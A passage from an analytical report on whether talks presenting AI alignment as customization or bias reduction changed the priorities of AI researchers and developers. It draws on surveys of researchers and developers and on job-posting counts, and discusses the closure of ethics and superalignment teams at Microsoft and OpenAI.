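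People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Some 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Specialized terms are also less familiar in any subject. Field deliberately chose terms of increasing difficulty, and more than 40 percent of these experts had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization" or "Markov random fields", both technical terms from machine learning itself. So one would expect the drop from 47 to 21 percent whether talks had taught a narrow version of alignment or nothing about it.

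### What researchers wanted more of

The best evidence on how researchers' priorities changed comes from repeated surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on 2,778 responses from October 2023 and compares them with similar surveys from 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did was 49 percent in 2016, 68 percent in the summer of 2022 and 70 percent in October 2023.

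ChatGPT, the Berlin talk and the AWS course all appeared between the last two surveys, so nearly all of the rise came before any of them. The later increase of two percentage points could easily be chance, since only 263 people answered this question in 2022.

The question also defined safety research very broadly, as any work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making them more capable. Respondents could answer "more" because they wanted fairer hiring software, feared extinction, or worried about hackers. A question about loss of control alone might well have drawn less support.

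Grace and colleagues tested part of this in 2023 by showing half of the respondents a fifth example of safety research, about bias, in addition to the four that everyone saw. The extra example made no difference to the answers. Perhaps respondents already counted work on bias as safety research, or perhaps most of them wanted more safety research whatever the examples were. Either way, the 70 percent can't be read as support for work on control or bias in particular.

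Another question was closer to the control meaning. It summarized the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced system would do literally what people told it to, even when they meant something else. In 2023, 41 percent of respondents called this a very important problem, and another 13 percent put it among the most important in the field. More than half thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. So a speaker could convince researchers that alignment is important without changing what they work on.

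Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

The survey also described 11 possible scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79 percent, and the figure for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, was 73 percent. When scenarios were ranked by extreme concern, biased systems that worsen injustice came sixth. One version of the control problem, a powerful AI that causes a catastrophe because people set its goals wrongly, came seventh. Both were well behind misinformation, but their similar ranking suggests that concern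 about bias had not replaced concern about loss of control among these researchers.

### One worry at a time

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected to Grace and colleagues' asking researchers for a probability of extinction, arguing that this treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of the number invited. Of the respondents, 77 percent worked at universities or research organizations.

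O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the largest, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9 percent and misinformation at 8.8 percent. Bias accounted for 4.5 percent, alignment and control 4.0, existential risk 3.4 and security 1.2. The team concluded that researchers see AI mostly as a normal technology and worry about how people use it.

The figure for existential risk is low partly because "alignment and control" was a separate category. If no answer fell into both, the two together come to 7.4 percent, more than bias. But not every answer under "alignment and control" concerned very capable systems. The example given is a worry about making high-stakes decisions with AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests", which could apply to a program that screens loan applications today. Adding some of the 3.8 percent who named inequality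 would also raise the share for bias. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more than the 3 percent worried about controlling or aligning future advanced AI. Karanam also reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This can be consistent with the results above, though the two seem to conflict, because the surveys measured different things. Someone could think extinction fairly likely and still write "fake news" when allowed only one worry. Neither survey covered what respondents were working on.

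A more recent comparison covers researchers and people in industry together. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, used answers from 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, collected in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, Reddit and similar channels. Most respondents were European. Some 46 percent of the practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83 percent of the public. Both groups were most negative about information integrity, meaning how far people can trust what AI systems produce. The main topics were copyright, creativity, consciousness and social effects, so the results give no figure for concern about loss of control. (Loakman and Lin wanted to know whether practitioners and the public were "aligned", which here just means that they agree.)

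*Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) found that professionals in language technology and members of the public were equally concerned about bias, fairness and misinformation. Respondents rated the categories that came up most often in the ethics statements of research papers, with bias and toxicity listed separately. Loss of control was not on the list, although respondents could add their own concerns.

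### What software developers worried about

Developers who build products with AI or use it to write code are a different population from conference authors. The largest survey of them that asked about ethics is the *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. Respondents could choose any number of "AI ethical responsibilities" as most important to them. Of the 33,701 who answered, 79.4 percent chose misinformation, 64.7 percent missing or incorrect attribution of sources, and 49.6 percent biased results. Energy use and the replacement of jobs each got a little over a third. Professional developers answered almost exactly like everybody else.

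Half of these developers cared about bias, but that does not necessarily mean the talks had a ready audience. Stack Overflow's announcement (2024) describes the option as bias "that does not represent a diversity of viewpoints", which is closer to whose opinions a model expresses than to whether it treats social groups differently. A developer annoyed by a chatbot's politics and one worried about sexist hiring advice could both have chosen it.

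The published answers include no option for loss of control or for security, so a developer who thought loss of control was the most serious problem could not show it by ticking a box. The list of options also framed the question by limiting which subjects people could choose between.

Stack Overflow asked a more relevant question in 2018. According to Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Scare Developers* (2018), about 28 percent of developers thought AI surpassing human intelligence was dangerous, and about as many were concerned about algorithms making important decisions. Only 19.8 percent were concerned about the automation of jobs. A sizable minority of developers therefore worried about very capable AI years before ChatGPT. Stack Overflow had changed the question by 2024, so the two surveys don't show whether that minority grew.

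| Survey | What people answered | Misinformation | Bias | Security | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers, 2024 | The one thing that worries them most | 8.8% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 4.0% for alignment and control, 3.4% for existential risk |
| Stack Overflow, developers, 2024 | All the responsibilities that matter most to them | 79.4% | 49.6% | Not listed | Not listed |

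The percentages in the two rows aren't comparable, because choosing several concerns from a list is much easier than naming one. In both rows, misinformation is well ahead of bias. In the Berlin talk, by contrast, bias was the main problem and false information got little attention.

Smaller studies examined the problems developers saw in their own work. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) covered people who build software on existing models, the surveyed group closest to the audience of the talks and tutorials. Seven of 16 interviewees raised risks in fine-tuning data, including biased, inappropriate or personally sensitive content. Five mentioned malicious use of their software, and six mentioned irresponsible or unintended use. In a follow-up survey, developers gave malicious use an average importance score of 4.35 and irresponsible or unintended use 4.21. These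 developers saw bias partly as a matter of cleaning data, which fits the practical way vendors taught the subject, but they may have thought so before they heard of alignment.

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners about all the software their organizations made, not only AI. Of these, 57 percent said the software raised ethical concerns, though only 8 percent reported several. Twelve people described risks to sensitive information, such as health or financial records, and possible data breaches. Ten were concerned about extensive collection and storage of user data, and eight said companies encouraged teams to gather more data than they disclosed. Developers encounter such problems in ordinary product work, and conference talks on alignment would have had to compete with them for attention.

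### How to test whether talks changed priorities

Even a well-designed survey of developers' opinions in 2024 could not show whether talks had influenced them. Developers might have cared about bias because speakers told them to, or speakers might have chosen the topic because developers already cared about it. To tell which, researchers would need to measure the same people's priorities before and after a talk, know who heard it, and follow a similar group who didn't.

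Suppose researchers ask developers whether they have tested a product for bias in the past three months. They ask once before a conference and again six months later. The estimated effect of a talk is then

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A₀ and A₁ are the shares answering yes before and after among people who heard the talk, and B₀ and B₁ are the same shares among people who did not. If the share rises from 20 to 34 percent in the first group and from 20 to 30 percent in the second, the effect is 4 percentage points. An organizer who surveyed only the people who heard the talk would see a rise of 14 points and credit the talk with all of it, including the part due to ChatGPT, new laws or a change in company policy.

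The calculation is valid only if the two groups would have changed equally without the talk. That is doubtful if people choose which talks to attend, because a developer whose manager has just assigned them to a fairness project is more likely to attend a talk about bias. Assigning places in an oversubscribed workshop by lottery would avoid this problem.

To test the framing, and not just the effect of hearing about RLHF, the researchers could give both groups the same technical talk but describe a chatbot's bad answer to one group as bias and to the other as a sign that people can't yet control what models do. The follow-up would have to ask about work on both subjects, since a talk might increase work on bias without reducing the time spent on control. If the true shares testing for bias six months later were 20 percent in one group and 30 percent in the other, the researchers would need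 about 290 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

None of these surveys and experiments meets all the conditions. Grace and colleagues can compare years, but they surveyed different samples and did not ask who had heard which talks. Stack Overflow's 2024 question about ethical responsibilities differed from its 2018 question, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 2024 result.

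Field's study, the closest in design, included an experiment that randomly assigned respondents to read one of four articles and asked them to rate nine statements about AI before and after. Three of the articles warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a *Wired* news story that mentioned neither extinction nor highly advanced AI. Concern about AI risk rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per article, so the experiment could have missed anything but a large effect. It also measured beliefs right after a few minutes of reading, not what people later worked on.

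At a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, Soares, a co-author of MIRI's 2014 agenda, argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Kestin raised counterarguments. They surveyed the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

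This is reasonable evidence that an hour's event can change what newcomers say about AI risk that same evening. But there was no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt pressured to agree. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about extinction, and many worked outside science. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, but people can agree with this without changing what they do each day, whether or not they work in machine learning.

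Both experiments also tested warnings about advanced AI, but neither tested what happens when a speaker presents alignment as customization or bias reduction. The AWS course, with its hundreds of thousands of enrollments, would have been a good place to test this. DeepLearning.AI could have shown randomly chosen learners a different version of the short video on the purpose of alignment, then asked all learners a few months later what they had built and what they had tested it for.

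## Job postings, team changes and hiring

Job postings show what employers were looking for, which surveys of developers' opinions can't. If talks about alignment changed whom companies hired, postings after 2022 might list different skills than earlier ones. Several groups have counted postings that mention responsible AI, AI ethics or AI safety, but their results differ by up to a factor of ten, largely because they searched for different words.

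In *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues examined 4,457,851 US postings for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. The data came from Lightcast, which collects job advertisements from more than 65,000 websites. The researchers searched for 30 keywords about ethics and 58 about governance. About 6 percent of AI postings featured such skills in 2018 and about 10 percent in 2023. (These figures seem to describe ethics and governance separately, since at least 14 percent of postings over the whole period matched one or the other.) There were about as many AI postings in 2023 as in 2018, so the number featuring these skills grew by roughly two-thirds.

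Most of this has little to do with alignment in any of its four meanings. The ethics terms included privacy, transparency and accountability, and the governance terms included compliance, risk management and stakeholder engagement. A bank's posting for a data scientist who knew privacy law could be counted. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that most of the people in these jobs would not have titles like "AI Ethics Manager", and that their analysis doesn't fully separate specialists from everyone else.

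The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives a much narrower count. It also uses Lightcast's data, but its ethics and governance category has only eight terms. Three are "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "ethical AI". The other five cover security, risk, knowledge of AI, how people interact with it, and which country's rules apply to data. In 2025, 0.05 percent of all US postings used at least one of the eight terms, while 2.56 percent mentioned any AI skill. The eight terms therefore appeared in about 2 percent of AI postings, or very roughly 19,000 advertisements. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 0.02 percent for the same category in 2024, or about 1 percent of AI postings.

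The doubling is less certain than it looks, because the figures are so small that rounding could hide a large difference and because Stanford HAI added 24 skills to its overall list between the two editions.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found a similar level across 22 countries. The share of AI postings containing terms such as "responsible AI", "ethical AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety" rose from nearly zero in 2019 to 0.9 percent in 2025, and grew faster from 2024.

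| Count | Postings | What the researchers looked for | Share of AI postings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiese and colleagues | United States, 2023 | 30 ethics and 58 governance keywords | About 10% |
| Stanford HAI | United States, 2024 | Ethics, governance and regulation category | About 1% |
| Stanford HAI | United States, 2025 | Same category, with the eight terms above | About 2% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | 22 countries, year to March 2025 | "Responsible AI", "AI safety" and similar terms | 0.9% |

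None of these counts separates work on bias from work on loss of control. A company seeking someone to test a hiring tool for sexism and a laboratory seeking someone to study deceptive models would each count once. Employers could have moved entirely from one kind of work to the other without changing the totals.

### Why counting the word "alignment" would mislead

A search of job postings for "alignment" would return many that have nothing to do with making an AI system behave as somebody intends, because employers often use the word in its ordinary business sense. A product manager may have to "drive alignment" between sales and engineering, and a consultant may have to keep a project "in alignment with" a client's strategy.

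Language about alignment has probably become more common in AI job postings. Magrini's *Emerging skills in AI jobs* compared postings from January 2022 to April 2026 and found that employers increasingly wanted cross-functional collaboration and stakeholder management. Demand for cross-functional collaboration nearly doubled between the second and third quarters of 2025, then more than doubled in the fourth. Magrini did not count "alignment", but people who write about stakeholders and cross-functional teams tend to write about alignment too.

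Suppose 2,000 AI job postings in a year are for work on aligning AI systems, and another 50,000 use "align" in the business sense. A search for the word returns 52,000 postings, of which fewer than 4 percent are relevant. If the business use spreads to 80,000 postings the next year and the number of AI alignment jobs stays the same, the search returns 82,000 postings, an increase of 58 percent.

Magrini's finding about "trustworthiness" may have a similar problem. Demand for it in AI jobs rose more than 6,000 percent after early 2022, and the median advertised salary for these jobs rose from $84,400 in 2022 to $181,100 in 2025. Magrini takes this as a sign that employers will pay more for people with the skill. But an employer may want either a trustworthy employee or someone who can make an AI system trustworthy. If the mix of the two changed, salaries could have risen because the postings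 were for different kinds of jobs.

Even the term "AI" in a job posting can be misleading. Indeed Hiring Lab examined the text around AI terms in several hundred thousand postings to separate real AI work from passing mentions. According to HR Dive, about a quarter of the US postings that mentioned AI gave no clear idea of how the employer would use it, and 14 percent mentioned using AI in recruitment, which doesn't describe the job itself.

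Lightcast avoids much of this confusion by searching for the phrase "AI alignment", but such a narrow phrase misses relevant jobs. Lightcast lists RLHF as a robotics skill, along with servomotors and motion planning. A posting for an engineer to train a chatbot on people's preferences would therefore count toward the robotics figure if it never mentioned safety or alignment.

### What the jobs involved

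*What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), which came out before ChatGPT, examines 79 job postings that set out responsibilities for putting AI ethics into practice. The researchers found them by searching LinkedIn, Indeed and SimplyHired every two months, and coded the occupations as technical or non-technical. That division doesn't correspond to the four meanings of alignment. For example, a technical employee who checks a data set for unequal treatment of social groups would be working on bias reduction, while one who looks for ways a model could fail might be working on control or doing the testing that any software company needs.

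The researchers searched for terms such as "AI ethics lead", "responsible AI lead" and "fairness" researcher or engineer, but not for "safety" or "alignment". Their sample is useful for learning what an AI ethicist did, but it can't show whether employers wanted more work on bias than on control, because the search terms were skewed toward bias.

Job titles are unreliable in other ways. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of people working on AI ethics at eight technology companies, found the work under headings such as responsible AI, AI ethics, and trust and safety. Many people in trust and safety do not work on AI ethics, so a count of AI ethics staff would be too high if it included everyone under that heading and would miss some if it left them all out.

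Companies also add this work to existing jobs. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) found AI-related language in 51 percent of 1,143 US postings for privacy jobs. This language was spread across legal, compliance and governance postings rather than concentrated in a separate occupation. Most of this work would fit none of the four meanings. For example, a privacy lawyer who checks whether a company may use customers' records to train a model isn't deciding how the model should behave.

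Wiese and colleagues tried to identify the skills typical of ethics and governance jobs with a measure called the location quotient:

LQ = (k / n) / (P / N)

Here k is the number of governance postings that ask for a skill, and n is the total number of governance postings. P is the number of all postings that ask for the skill, and N is the total number of postings. If 12 percent of governance postings and 3 percent of all postings mention risk management, the quotient is 4. Risk management and legal compliance came out as typical of AI governance, partly because the researchers had used the terms "risk management" and "compliance" to select the governance postings.

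The people who compare a model's answers are also hard to classify. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic recruited them for an early project mainly from US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The company selected the most prolific workers and didn't filter them by how often they agreed with others. It later hired people through the freelancing site Upwork. About 68 percent of the workers were white, and more than 70 percent had an undergraduate or master's degree.

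For its later Claude 3 models, Anthropic worked with companies that manage workers who chose preferred answers, rated answers by a range of criteria and tried to provoke unsafe behavior. The same worker could therefore work on instruction following as well as toxicity or dangerous information. Post-training engineers have equally flexible duties. Counts of ordinary job postings may miss workers who find tasks through an online marketplace.

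By 2025 some suppliers were offering engineers to do alignment, which they explicitly described as product work. Ryz Labs' *AI Alignment for Startups* (2025) calls alignment both a product and a technical issue, and recommends thumbs-up buttons, small amounts of human-labeled data and models that other companies have already aligned. It promises fewer harmful or "off-brand" results and a lower risk of biased behavior. The company supplies Latin American engineers to startups, so the page is an advertisement and not evidence of demand, but it is a clear example of customization, instruction following and bias reduction sold as one service.

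Much-discussed work doesn't always become a separate job. In *Prompt Engineer*, Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) analyzed 20,662 LinkedIn postings from April 2025 for prompt engineers and four established data and AI occupations, and found that only 72, about 0.35 percent, were for prompt engineers. But Stanford HAI counted 22,227 US postings in 2025 that listed prompt engineering as a skill. Talks could similarly have taught thousands of developers to customize a model without creating many jobs with "alignment" in the title.

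### Two teams that companies closed

Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in March 2023, during companywide layoffs of about 10,000 people. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the rest of the company. OpenAI formed its Superalignment team that July to find ways to control systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, and said other research groups would continue the work.

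Microsoft's team dealt mostly with the effects of products on people, and OpenAI's dealt with systems that did not yet exist. Both closed within 14 months, so the closures don't simply show work on bias replacing work on control. Microsoft also made its decision before the Berlin talk and the AWS course. OpenAI had been describing alignment to customers as instruction following for about a year and a half when it created a team to work on control, so its narrow public definition did not prevent it from investing in the wider problem.

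Closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce the work done, because its members may do the same job elsewhere in the company. But a dedicated team usually has its own budget and a manager who can object to a product. Its former members may have neither, and you couldn't see that loss by comparing staff numbers before and after the closure.

### Possible causes of the changes in hiring

None of these sources isolates the effect of framing on hiring, and the timing gives only limited support to the idea that talks had much influence. According to Wiese and colleagues, the share of finance and insurance postings that asked for AI ethics skills rose from 0.26 percent in 2018 to 0.62 percent in 2021, and was 0.66 percent in both 2022 and 2023. About nine-tenths of the rise therefore came before OpenAI introduced InstructGPT to its customers. In professional, scientific and technical services, the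 share fell from 0.71 percent in 2022 to 0.54 percent in 2023, the year of the Berlin talk and the AWS course.

The later growth that Indeed and Stanford HAI found came after many of the talks, but also after a much larger increase in demand for generative AI. Lightcast's *The Generative AI Job Market* reports that postings for generative AI skills rose from 55 in January 2021 to nearly 10,000 in May 2025, with the sharpest acceleration beginning in early 2023. In Stanford HAI's annual figures, US postings that named generative AI itself rose from 15,741 in 2023 to 66,635 in 2024. Companies that put chatbots in front of customers would have needed people to prevent embarrassing answers even without the talks about alignment.

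Layoffs complicate the comparison, because when companies stop hiring programmers but still need compliance staff, the share of AI postings that mention ethics can rise without any new interest in ethics. Wiese and colleagues suggest that cuts across the technology industry may explain the drop in AI postings in 2023. The Atlanta Fed's *By Degree(s)* (2025) also found that the share of US postings requiring AI skills dipped that year, then rose 0.4 percentage points to 1.7 percent in 2024.

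Regulation is another plausible cause, although Indeed Hiring Lab found no correlation across countries between the strength of AI laws and the share of AI postings that mentioned responsible AI. The Netherlands had the highest share among the large markets it compared, at 1.7 percent, despite limited regulation. This is weaker evidence against regulation as a cause than it seems, because multinational companies often publish nearly the same advertisement everywhere. If a European law led such a company to mention responsible AI in all its postings, the American share would rise too, and the comparison would hide the law's effect.

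Differences between occupations suggest that older rules influence how often job postings mention responsible AI. Among US postings for AI jobs, Indeed found the highest shares mentioning it in law, at 3.5 percent, and in banking and finance, at 2.3 percent. Postings for technology occupations generally put less emphasis on it. Lawyers and banks had to justify their decisions long before ChatGPT, and they are unlikely to attend Python conferences.

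Wiese and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found AI ethics skills most often in postings for computer research scientists, at nearly 5 percent. But they divided by all postings in an occupation, whereas Indeed divided by AI postings only. Computer scientists' jobs involve AI far more often than lawyers' jobs do, so computer scientists can lead on one measure and lawyers on the other. (The manuscript by Wiese and colleagues also prints the same five percentages for the leading ethics occupations and the leading governance occupations, which is probably a copying error in one of the lists.)

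Laboratory strategy and philanthropic funding could matter more for research on loss of control, because relatively few people do it. A grant for ten researchers might double the size of a small nonprofit but would not be noticeable among hundreds of thousands of job postings. The same could be true of a laboratory's decision to open or close one team. National job data is therefore a poor way to detect changes in this kind of work.

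Employers may also have influenced the talks. AWS designed its course to prepare people to build applications, and speakers at developer conferences had good reason to teach skills their listeners' employers wanted. If companies were already looking for people to adapt models to their products, the use of "alignment" to mean customization would have spread because it matched the available work.

A better test would compare the duties in one company's postings over several years with what its managers and engineers had heard about alignment. Researchers would have to read the duties, not just count words, because a company could rename its content-filtering job "alignment engineer" after a conference and still hire the person it would have hired under the old title.
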